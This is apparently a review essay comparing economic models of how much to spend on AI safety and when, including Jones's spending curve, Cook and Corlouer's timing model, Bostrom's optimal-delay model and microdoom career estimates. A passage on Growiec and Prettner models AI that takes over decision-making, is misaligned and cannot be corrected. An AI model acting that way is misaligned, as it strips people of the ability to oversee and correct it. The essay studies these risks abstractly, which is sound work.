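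*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a result from computer security that supports the same conclusion. Gordon and Loeb found in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss it protects against. For example, if spending z reduces a removable loss L to L × exp(−kz), the total cost is lowest at z = ln(kL)/k. As a share of the loss this is ln(kL)/(kL), which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. Jones puts the removable loss in his baseline at about 0.6 years of GDP, after allowing for people being ten years older when the danger arrives. The limit is then about 0.22 years of GDP, or 2.2% a year for a decade. His 15.8% a year comes to 1.58 years of GDP, which is well above the limit.

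Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect on the answer as dividing the baseline risk by ten. Jones notes that the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is 0.1%, so zero is also the corrected answer for his 1% risk. At that risk, the first dollar spent returns about 42 cents. Spending becomes worthwhile when the baseline risk passes roughly 2.4%, and the 15.8% he calculates for a 1% risk is the right answer for a 10% risk.

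This weakens his claim that even a 1% risk justifies enormous spending, but higher estimates of the risk can still justify it. The AI researchers in the survey he cites gave median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with his other baseline values, the corrected optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year. That is far more than anyone spends now, but it assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

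### Averaging over what nobody knows

Jones's 10 million simulations also vary the value of life and the number of years before the danger arrives. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. If people also care about a future generation as large as the present one, the average rises to 18.4% and the share of simulations with zero spending falls to 15%. If the baseline risk can be anywhere up to 10% instead of 2%, the average is 20.7% and the share with zero spending is 12.8%.

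Each simulation finds the best budget for a government that already knows φ and ξ, so the 8.1% average of those budgets is not the best choice for a government that doesn't know them. That government should choose the single budget that does best on average across all the simulations, which is nearly 11% of GDP with Jones's ranges and his way of counting costs. For the same reason, the simulations in which the best budget is zero don't imply a one-in-three chance that spending nothing is the sensible choice today, although they do suggest that finding out how effective safety work is would be very valuable.

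These figures change greatly when every year of cost is counted. By a rough calculation, the best budget is then zero in about 85% of the simulations in the main case. The best single budget across those simulations is also zero, because the first dollar spent returns about 52 cents on average. If the baseline risk can be anywhere up to 10%, the best single budget is about 4% of GDP a year.

All of this assumes the draws are independent. The earlier example of a research programme that works best when the risk is small shows why that matters, and a simplified version of Jones's model shows how much. Suppose the mitigable share is one half, the baseline risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, and ξ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8.

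- If the two are independent, spending one year's GDP removes 0.25 points on average.
- If the larger risk always comes with the lower ξ, it removes 0.175 points.
- If the larger risk always comes with the higher ξ, it removes 0.325 points.

Counting costs as Jones does, the best budget is 11.6% of GDP when the size of the risk and the ease of reducing it are independent, 10.6% when large risks are hard to reduce, and 12.2% when they are easy to reduce. The benefit of a given budget varies more across these cases, by almost a factor of two. An analyst who looked only at the recommended budget would therefore conclude that the correlation hardly matters, but someone comparing AI safety with another use of the money needs to know the benefit.

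### Curves with other shapes

Other economists have used quite different curves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a civilisation that keeps growing richer while its technology grows more dangerous. Their model has a *hazard rate*, the probability of catastrophe per year if none has happened yet, instead of a single danger at the end of a decade. The hazard rate is

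δ̄ × Aᵅ × xᵝ,

where A is the level of technology, δ̄ is a constant, and x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps instead of giving up for safety. (This x is what remains after safety spending, the reverse of Jones's.) The exponents are elasticities. In their main simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so a 1% rise in technology raises the hazard by 1%, and keeping 1% less of possible consumption lowers it by 2%.

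When β is 2, giving up a tenth of consumption multiplies the hazard by 0.9², or 0.81, a reduction of 19%. The next tenth removes 17% of the original hazard, and the last tenth removes 1%. Any β above 1 gives diminishing returns. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend this assumption with an argument from first principles and with Shulman and Thornley's estimates of what safety spending achieves, which are themselves judgments. The hazard goes to zero as people give up all consumption, so the model has no minimum hazard that spending can't remove.

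Whether policy can prevent catastrophe in the long run depends on whether β is larger than α. If it is not, society cannot lower the hazard without becoming poorer, and eventual catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to nothing. With the paper's values, and with extra consumption mattering less as people get richer, the hazard eventually falls by about 0.4% a year while consumption grows by 0.8%. If β were 4, the hazard would fall by about 0.7% a year. In an early draft written alone, Aschenbrenner similarly warned that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if the returns to safety research diminish quickly enough.

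Earlier versions of this work used a third shape for the hazard, which Growiec and Prettner (2025) write in *The Economics of p(doom)* as m̄ × Cᵉ × H⁻ᵝ, where m̄ is a constant, C is consumption and H is the amount of "safety goods" that society has accumulated. The hazard has constant elasticity in H itself, so every doubling of H cuts it by the same percentage, however large H already is.

The table shows the relative reduction in the remaining risk when spending doubles from three starting points. The last row uses an elasticity of 0.275, as in Jones's baseline.

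| Curve | From 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP | From 10% to 20% | From 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with a floor (Jones's baseline) | 0.3% | 17% | 6% |
| Exponential with no floor (φ = 1, ξ = 0.5) | 0.7% | 50% | 94% |
| Power of consumption kept (β = 2) | 0.2% | 21% | 89% |
| Constant elasticity in safety spending | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The exponential curve assumes that every extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. Without a floor, spending five years' worth of GDP would remove 97% of the risk. A floor scales down the returns on small budgets, and at large budgets it makes up most of the remaining risk, so Jones's elasticity rises from zero to a peak and then falls back towards zero. A modeller who thinks some of the risk comes from actors whom no safety budget could influence, such as a hostile government, has a reason to include a floor.

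Under constant elasticity, the first dollars spent reduce risk the most. This matters more for present decisions than anything else in the table, because present spending is so low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, though they think this greatly underestimates the spending that counts. If a funder doubled a budget of that size for ten years, the risk would fall by 17% with a constant elasticity of 0.275. With Jones's baseline curve, applied to an American economy of about $30 trillion, it would fall by about 0.001%. Although the two curves have the same elasticity at 15.8% of GDP, their elasticities at $100 million differ by a factor of roughly 15,000.

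Both figures are hard to believe. Constant elasticity cannot hold at very low spending, since the risk would go to infinity as spending went to zero. But the exponential curve's slope at small budgets comes from a guess about the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, and the first billion dollars, spent on the most obvious safety problems, might easily reduce risk more per dollar than the average over thirty trillion. Logarithmic returns to staff, which cost-effectiveness estimates often assume, give similarly large returns to early effort.

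In Jones's model, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, the first dollar of safety spending has a finite effect, so when the risk is low enough the best policy is to spend nothing. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which starts in 1949, society spends nothing on safety until about 2049, and the hazard rises throughout. They call zero spending a potentially unappealing feature and note that a small change to the curve relating risk to spending, near zero spending, would remove it without affecting the long run. If risk instead has a constant elasticity in safety goods, some spending is always worthwhile.

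In every curve here, the first dollar is at least as effective as later ones. A project that achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size needs an S-shaped curve, and models of when to spend are better suited to such curves.

### The value of removing a point of risk

Growiec and Prettner work mainly on the other side of the calculation, which is how much risk people should accept and so how much a reduction is worth. They write the probability of AI doom as a chain with two routes:

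p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI (AI able to do all economically valuable work) arrives, p₂ that it takes over decision-making, p₃ that its goals are misaligned from the start, and p₄ that it cannot be corrected if its goals go wrong later. A system that starts out aligned can still cause extinction in this last way, which limits how much alignment research can reduce the risk. If the AI certainly arrives and takes over, and p₃ is 30% and p₄ is 40%, the probability of extinction is 58%. Lowering p₃ by 10 points, to 20%, lowers the probability of extinction by only 6 points, to 52%, because some systems that start out aligned still go wrong later and cannot be corrected.

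They then calculate the largest chance of immediate misalignment that a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, when the alternative is ordinary growth with no takeover. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and the planner discounts the future at 1% a year. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, and so has no upper limit, the planner accepts a 40% chance of extinction. If utility has an upper limit, as it does with only moderately higher risk aversion, the planner accepts about 6 chances in a million.

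These thresholds differ by a factor of almost 70,000. Jones avoids much of this sensitivity by basing the value of life on the $10 million that American regulators use. Growiec and Prettner conclude that current efforts are vastly insufficient, which follows easily if the tolerable risk is a few in a million. But the thresholds don't account for what a dollar of safety research achieves, so setting a budget also requires a curve like Jones's that relates spending to risk. Growiec and Prettner also object that Jones treats the danger as a single event, whereas an AI that cannot be corrected might cause extinction long after takeover. In that case, ten years of spending may reduce risk by less than his curve assumes.

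### What counts as spending

Lashkari called the paper "admirably bold" and did not object to working on an important problem without data, but he raised several objections to the curve. Jones relies on a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Lashkari pointed out that the deaths and costs of a pandemic are well defined, while it is much less clear what money spent on AI risk would buy. He also doubted that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most of the safety measures experts propose would also affect development. If a measure mainly slows AI down, its cost is the benefit people lose by waiting, which the curve's horizontal axis leaves out because it measures spending as a share of GDP.

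He also raised *ambiguity aversion*, the preference for the choice that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. In Jones's model, this preference can reduce spending. The worst case in his ranges is a 2% risk with a mitigable share of zero, where spending can't reduce the risk, so a planner who prepares for that case spends nothing. If the lower limits for φ and ξ are both 0.2 instead, the same planner spends about 2% of GDP, counting costs as Jones does.

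Jones's August 2025 slides do not address these points. He keeps the same calibration and ends by asking which measures would work, listing slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI (systems built for one purpose, such as medical research) as possibilities. He also says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, a third of one percent of American GDP. Over ten years that costs about $2,900 per person, so if a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points. His baseline curve gives a reduction of only 0.011 points. His instinct that $100 billion would be well spent is reasonable, but it seems to assume that initial spending lowers risk faster than it does in his model. In January 2026 he told an interviewer that he couldn't give the exact right number (Gilson, 2026).

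### Calibrating effectiveness with computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) measures safety effort as a share of a company's computing power, which the company divides between research that makes its AI more capable, safety research, and serving customers. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the company takes 18 months to build AI that outperforms the top human experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that scales down the hazard from then on. The model measures the trade-off as service that customers lose, so it needs no conversion into GDP.

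Gan starts from a scenario in which full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more moved early on, lowers that chance to 51%. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If full speed has a 25% chance of catastrophe, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

The relative reductions are 32% and 44%, and the cuts are 24 and 11 points, so neither number carries over from one baseline to the other. What stays nearly constant is the cut in *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the hazard over the whole period, which falls by about 48% both times. If a policy multiplies the cumulative hazard by h, the risk becomes

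r₁ = 1 − (1 − r₀)ʰ.

With h at 0.52, a 1% risk falls to 0.52%, a relative reduction of about 48%. A 95% risk falls to 79%, a relative reduction of only 17%. This form suits a danger that people face month after month, because halving the monthly hazard helps less when the danger has many chances to strike. Whether analysts apply the 48% to the risk or to the hazard makes no practical difference if they think the risk is small, but it matters a lot if they think the risk is large.

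The 48% is no better supported than Jones's one half. Gan takes the calibration from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the results as a scenario built on judgments of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as unknown from the start, which is closer to a regulator's actual position. Gan also tests rules that a regulator must fix before learning how well safety research works. Committing early does little harm in these tests unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities, in which case some of the money spent on safety brings the dangerous systems closer.

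*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. Each company chooses how to divide its resources between speed and safety, and a policy changes the risk by changing those choices. Giving every company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether the technology is safer or more dangerous when it arrives depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. The same subsidy could therefore lower the risk in one market and raise it in another. Jones's model cannot represent this effect because it uses a spending curve for society as a whole, on which more spending always lowers the risk.

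## Models of when to spend and how long to delay

The government in Jones's model spends the same share of GDP every year until the danger arrives. A charitable fund can instead invest its money and spend more later, but the danger may arrive first. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder who controls all the money that donors have committed to reducing AI risk. The funder wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well, and the model's user defines what that means, for example that no existential catastrophe follows.

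### From money to a chance of success

The funder starts with a sum of money M, which earns interest at rate r, and each year spends x on research and y on influence. Research (R) includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence (I) is the funder's degree of control over AGI development, through anything from personal contacts to legislation. Writing a prime for the change per year, the three stocks follow

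M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = xᵃ × Rᵇ − uR

I′ = yᵍ × Iʰ × c − vI.

The exponents a and g are below 1, which gives diminishing returns to each year's spending. Cook's best guesses are 0.3 for a and 0.2 for g, so doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget produces only 15% more new influence. At that value of a, a sum spread evenly over ten years buys five times as much research as the same sum spent in one year. The exponents b and h determine whether an existing stock makes further additions cheaper or more expensive.

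The terms uR and vI represent the value that research and influence lose over time. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as AI methods change, while influence halves in under three years, which is a reason to buy it shortly before AGI arrives. The factor c is a reason to buy influence earlier, because it falls as more groups compete to influence AI developers. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy 2% as much.

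Research and influence then combine into *preparedness*, S:

S = [wRᵏ + (1 − w)Iᵏ]^(1/k).

The weight w is the importance of research, and k determines how easily one stock can replace the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−l(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance and l is the steepness of the curve. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

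U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × exp(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate d is 2% a year, mostly to allow for other disasters that would make the work useless. Success in 2100 therefore counts for about a fifth as much as success in 2022, so U is a score and not a probability, and 1 − U is not the risk.

### Where one more step is worth most

Q follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Each step in the table below adds the same amount of preparedness, enough to double the odds of success.

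| Steps taken | Chance of success | Gain from the last step, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | |
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 17.4% | 7.9 |
| 3 | 29.6% | 12.2 |
| 4 | 45.7% | 16.1 |
| 5 | 62.7% | 17.0 |
| 6 | 77.1% | 14.4 |
| 7 | 87.1% | 10.0 |
| 8 | 93.1% | 6.0 |
| 9 | 96.4% | 3.3 |

Returns rise until the chance of success, Q, reaches 50% and then fall, whereas on Jones's exponential curve they only fall. The gain from a very small step is proportional to Q(1 − Q), so it is about five times as large at 50% as at 5% or 95%.

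The steep part of the curve is further away when the problem is harder. Cook and Corlouer define an easy, a medium and a hard case by the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately (25%, 10% and 4%) and by the steepness of the curve (0.20, 0.10 and 0.05). Solving the formula for S₀ shows that the funder needs 5.5 more units of preparedness to reach an even chance of success in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard one. They assume the S shape without evidence, and there are no observations of success or failure to fit a curve to.

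### What more money buys, and why a poor funder saves

Cook and Corlouer also varied the funder's starting money, which they put at $4 billion. The last column is calculated from their scores.

| Starting money | Success score | Gain per extra $100 million since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 0.031 | |
| $40 million | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| $2 billion | 0.219 | 0.008 |
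| $4 billion | 0.317 | 0.005 |
| $6 billion | 0.386 | 0.003 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 0.0008 |

The score is 0.092 with a tenth of the money, 0.317 with the full sum and 0.668 with ten times the sum. It is above zero even with almost no money, because AGI might go well anyway and the funder already has some research and influence.

The gain per dollar falls in every row, even though the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. Spending on preparedness has sharply diminishing returns, which seem to outweigh the steepening part of the curve. An S-shaped success curve therefore doesn't imply that a small budget is wasted until it reaches some critical size.

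The S-shape affects when the funder should spend. A funder with a tenth of the money does best to save at first, while one with ten times the money spends at a much higher rate. An invented example shows why. Suppose preparedness is proportional to money spent, savings double if the funder waits, and AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after the savings have doubled.

- A poor funder can afford one step from the earlier table. Spending it now gives a 9.5% chance of success whenever AGI arrives. Waiting leaves the chance at 5% if AGI comes early and buys two steps, or 17.4%, if it comes late, for an average of 11.2%.
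- A rich funder can afford five steps. Spending now gives 62.7%. Waiting gives 5% or 98.2%, for an average of 51.6%.

The poor funder should wait and the rich one should spend, but being poor is a reason to wait only when success is also unlikely. If the poor funder's chance of success were already 50%, spending at once would be slightly better (66.7% against 65% for waiting), because the funder would be past the rising part of the curve.

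The effect of a harder problem on the best spending rate also depends on when AGI is expected. If the median date is 2030, a harder problem raises the best rate over the rest of the decade from about 25% of the funder's money a year to about 35%. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it lowers the rate from 15–18% a year to 5–9%, because the funder has time to save for a later push.

### Can research replace influence?

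The effect of a research programme in this model depends on how much influence the funder has. Suppose the stock of research is 16, the stock of influence is 4, and the two have equal weight.

| How well one replaces the other | Preparedness | Gain from one more unit of research | Gain from one more unit of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (k = 1) | 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cook's best guess (k = 0.3) | 8.6 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
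| Very poorly (k = −10) | 4.3 | 0.00 | 1.07 |

If research and influence are perfect substitutes, a unit of research is worth the same however little influence there is. The scarcer stock limits what the other can achieve when they are very poor substitutes, so better alignment methods achieve almost nothing if no developer will adopt them.

Cook and Corlouer judged that the funder had much more research than influence, after allowing for the weights. When the two are very poor substitutes, the best plan is therefore to spend fast to gain influence. When they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which lasts longer and has milder diminishing returns. In Cook and Corlouer's standard case, the split is roughly equal. One parameter that nobody has measured can move most of the budget from one activity to the other. A relative risk reduction for "alignment research"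 also depends on unstated assumptions about k and about how much influence will exist when the research is ready.

### Guesses from 2022

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3% of their AI safety money each year, should spend between 5% and 35%. Their inputs date from that time, when the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040. More than half of the wealth from which they derived their $4 billion figure belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks. In the table above, halving the money lowers the score from 0.317 to 0.219, which roughly indicates the effect of that loss in the model. They also assumed that the money was growing by 20% a year, but the same calculation without his fortune gives about 6%. With slower growth the best spending rate is lower, though still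 above what funders were spending.

The model has around 40 inputs that a user can set. Cook wrote that he had thought about each of his guesses for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more", and he later drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges. Among schedules that spend a fixed share every year, the best one across all the draws spends 4–6%, near the bottom of the earlier range. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) also estimates the value of better forecasts. If a funder who is nearly certain of a median date of 2039 becomes nearly certain of 2027 and changes the schedule to match, the score rises by 35–40%. The opposite change raises it by about 20%, and shifts of less than ten points in the funder's confidence have little effect on the score.

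Cook and Corlouer name several limits themselves:

- The model leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which they expect is its biggest weakness. If there is a lot of it, they note, the funder's schedule hardly matters.
- Spending cannot delay AGI, so a policy that slows development has no effect in the model.
- Safety research and AI capabilities don't affect each other, although AI may speed up safety research and safety work may draw attention to AI.
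- Diminishing returns stay the same over time, although a shortage of good projects may ease as funders start new ones.
- The search for the best schedule doesn't always find it.

They also tell users to describe only the worlds in which the funder can make a difference, leaving out those where AGI will certainly go well or certainly go badly. This doesn't change the best schedule, but it greatly changes what the work is worth. If the funder can make a difference in half of all worlds, the increase from 0.092 to 0.317 is worth half as much. The schedule covers only timing, so a reader who wants to know whether the money would do more good elsewhere still needs an estimate like Jones's mitigable share.

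### Buying safety with time

Delay is the intervention in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Developers could launch a superintelligent AI now, at some risk of killing everyone, or wait while safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion g each year:

p(t) = p₀ × (1 − g)ᵗ.

This is a relative risk reduction that compounds, with the same shape as Jones's exponential curve but with time in place of money. Waiting has a cost because people die in the meantime. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, who have on average 40 years left, and assumes that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. Their yearly chance of death is then m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. With r = −ln(1 − g), life expectancy is highest if the launch comes as soon as the risk has fallen to

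p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

At that point, the harm from waiting a little longer equals the benefit. If risk falls by 10% a year, for example, p* is 18.6%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year before they could benefit from a successful launch.

The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column is calculated from the formula.

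| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

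If the starting risk is 50%, the best delay is zero when progress is 1% a year, nearly a decade at 10%, and under two years at 90%. The best delay is longest at intermediate rates because waiting isn't worthwhile when progress is slow and doesn't need to last long when it is fast.

Misjudging the rate can therefore lead to a large mistake in either direction. A government that starts from a risk of 50% and expects it to fall by 10% a year will wait 9.4 years. If the true rate is 1%, the risk will still be about 45% at the end, and by Bostrom's mortality figures a fifth of the people now alive will have died. If the true rate is 50%, more than half of the wait will have been unnecessary.

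The best delay also depends on the shape of the decline in risk. When the risk is 95%, cutting it by a tenth in the first year lowers it by 9.5 percentage points. On an S-shaped curve like Cook and Corlouer's, a year's work that cuts the *odds* of catastrophe by a tenth lowers the risk by only half a point. Putting that curve into Bostrom's model lengthens the best delay from about 15 years to about 40 if the starting risk is 95%, and shortens it from 8 months to none if the starting risk is 20%. The choice of curve matters mainly to people who think a launch today would probably be fatal.

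### A burst of progress at the end

Bostrom starts with a constant rate but then lets it vary, arguing that safety work will be most productive just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is available immediately and the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for one year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. This version also discounts the future by 3% a year, treats life after a successful launch as twice as good, and assumes some aversion to risk.

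The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each pause ends exactly when a slower phase begins. Raising the rate in the third phase from 5% to 10% lengthens the best pause for a 50% starting risk from 1.3 years to 4.1. The advice to pause briefly therefore follows fairly directly from the assumption that progress is fast only briefly. Bostrom explains why he expects this order of phases, but the rates are illustrative, and he advises readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

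The burst also leads to his more surprising advice to hurry towards AGI and pause afterwards. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk would be 20% today, and safety work lowers it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If developers could build AGI immediately, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of 10.5%. Taking the full ten years and pausing for 3.6 months leaves 8.3%. Hurrying therefore adds about two percentage points of risk but allows deployment nine years earlier. This result assumes that the burst is just as large after no preparation as after ten years of it. If researchers need those years to learn what to look for in the real system, the case for hurrying is weaker.

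### Objections to the rates

Some critics object to the values in the model. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom says he thinks Bostrom's paper favours acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and including them changes the answer even at the same rate of progress. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 forerunner, weighs a one-off AI risk against the continuing risk of other existential catastrophes, so ordinary deaths are not a reason to deploy sooner, as they are in Bostrom's model. If those other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of happening each year and AI risk falls by 10% a year from 50%, the best delay is about 38 years, compared with Bostrom's 9.4.

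Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Bostrom's model and notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. It examines how this rate affects a regulator who promises to limit both the monthly chance of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments. The total is just over 17 months, within the 30 months the schedule allows. If research is half as productive, the halvings take more than 34 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

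Gan's halving every 2.9 months is a fall of about 94% a year, faster than the 70% in Bostrom's best phase. Gan's figure is for the danger at a fixed level of capability and assumes that a company does only safety research, so the two measure slightly different things. Both are guesses, so a regulator who relied on either could promise something impossible.

Gan also divides the danger into *step hazard*, which comes from building a stronger model, and *state hazard*, which builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in use. A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard, so a pause without safety research just adds months of exposure. In Bostrom's basic model, by contrast, AI is dangerous only at launch. When he tests one alternative, in which the arrival of near-AGI systems doubles the death rate, the best pauses become somewhat shorter.

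In Gan's model, a company's computing power quadruples every year, so it can use a delay efficiently by putting everything into safety research first and then repeating the development path it would have followed at full speed. After a year's delay, capability research on that path needs only an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. Even if research is only just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. At the fitted productivity, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers spends 7.5 months on safety first, and they lose 4.1%.

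## Cost-effectiveness estimates for careers, grants and programmes

Cook and Corlouer's model describes a single funder with billions of dollars. Most people who ask what AI safety work is worth face a smaller decision, such as whether to take a job or fund one project, and they usually estimate the work's value by multiplying a few guesses.

A project's expected effect is its chance of success times the risk reduction that would not have happened without it. Suppose a $2 million grant has a 5% chance of removing 0.1 percentage points of risk, but other people would have removed 60% of that anyway. The expected reduction is 5% × 0.1 × 40%, or 0.002 percentage points. Because these numbers are so small, estimates are often given in *microdooms*. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, or 0.0001 percentage points. The grant averts an expected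 20 microdooms, at $100,000 each.

Multiplying a project's average chance of success by the average chance that nobody else would have succeeded overstates the project's effect if it tends to succeed in the same cases as other people. Suppose the technical problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the project has a 9% chance of solving it, but there is a 90% chance that somebody else would have. If it is hard, the chances are 1% and 10%. The project makes the difference 0.9% of the time in both cases. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 50%, gives 2.5%, nearly three times the correct figure.

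Other people may get the same result later, in which case the project only makes it available sooner. If dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years, a result that comes two years early has about a one in ten chance of mattering.

### An AI project in Rethink Priorities' model

The model built by Rethink Priorities draws at random whether a project has an effect and whether that effect is good or bad. By default, an AI "megaproject" costing billions of dollars has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it has an effect, the effect is good 70% of the time, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. The project therefore helps in about 1.9% of runs and does harm in about 0.8%.

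A reader who worked through these defaults estimated that spending $8 billion to $20 billion would reduce existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century. That would fit a success that removes about a third of the risk, since a third of 1.9% is 0.63%. Subtracting the harm lowers the estimate to 0.55%, or to 0.36% if bad effects were as large as good ones.

In the model's random draws, funding the project rarely changes whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and a success removes a third of it. In most of the successful runs, no catastrophe was coming, so the project prevents nothing. Of 150,000 runs, about 95 contain a catastrophe that the project prevents and about 12 contain one that it causes. The whole estimate depends on those 107 or so runs, and the model's average for a long future is very unstable because a few of them may involve futures with vastly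 more people than the rest.

The spread also matters to a funder who minds causing harm more than failing to prevent it. With these defaults, the project is not worthwhile if they give causing a catastrophe more than about eight times the weight of preventing one.

Some readers thought a 3% chance of success was far too low for $8 billion. Rethink Priorities' staff replied that if the technical problem is very hard, no amount of money may be enough, and if it is easy, the money probably isn't needed. Between those cases, they said, someone still has to persuade developers and governments to adopt the solution. They conceded that it would also be plausible to assume a higher chance of some effect and a lower chance that the effect is good, because spending billions of dollars is likely to change something.

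Some of the defaults look odd. The small AI project has a 3.6% chance of having an effect, higher than the megaproject's 2.7%, and the staff agreed with the reasoning of a reader who questioned this. Another reader noticed that a project against natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as the AI projects. The staff replied that much of its value came from preventing disasters well short of extinction. They had meant the defaults to reflect the best evidence but couldn't agree on the values, and they advised users to put "very little trust" in them.

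Readers also can't easily tell whether a figure is an absolute or a proportional cut in risk. The model works with proportional cuts, but the description of the small project gives a reduction in "absolute existential risk by a factor between 0.000001 and 0.000055". That is 1 to 55 microdooms if the cut is absolute, but 0.1 to 5.5 if it is a share of a 10% baseline. The megaproject's 0.6% is ambiguous in the same way. It is 6,000 microdooms at $1.3–3.3 million each if the cut is absolute, but 600 microdooms at $13–33 million each if it is a share of 10%.

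### What one more researcher adds

For a project, a modeller can at least guess the chance of success. For a career, the usual approach is to guess the effect of the whole field and work out how much of it depends on one more person. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a 2023 post by Nikola Jurkovic, does this in three ways and warns that the models are extremely naive.

In the first, returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of the field removes the same number of points. Jurkovic assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that going from nobody to the ideal number would remove 20 points of risk. This formula reproduces the result:

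points removed by n people = 20 × ln(n + 1) / ln(100,001).

Each doubling of the field lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1.2 percentage points, so adding one person to a field of 350 lowers it by 0.0049 points, or 49 microdooms. Adding one person to a field of 2,000 averts about 9 microdooms.

Another version assumes that risk falls in a straight line as the field grows. Growing from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, so each person averts 10 microdooms. The two versions also use different endpoints, so comparing them doesn't show how much the shape matters. The table therefore applies both shapes to both sets of endpoints. Only the 49 and the first 10 in the table are Jurkovic's own results.

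| People already in the field | 20 points from 0 to 100,000 people: logarithmic | Same endpoints: straight line | 10 points from 350 to 10,000 people: logarithmic | Same endpoints: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 49 | 2 | 85 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 2 | 15 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

With the same endpoints, the logarithmic curve gives 8 to 25 times the marginal effect of the straight line when the field is small, and the same or less when it is large. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* argued that anyone choosing a career should expect the field to grow, which lowers the value of joining it. If dangerous AI arrives when the field has 10,000 people, the logarithmic estimate for one extra person is 2 microdooms instead of 49. However, early researchers may do work that later researchers build on, which none of these curves accounts for.

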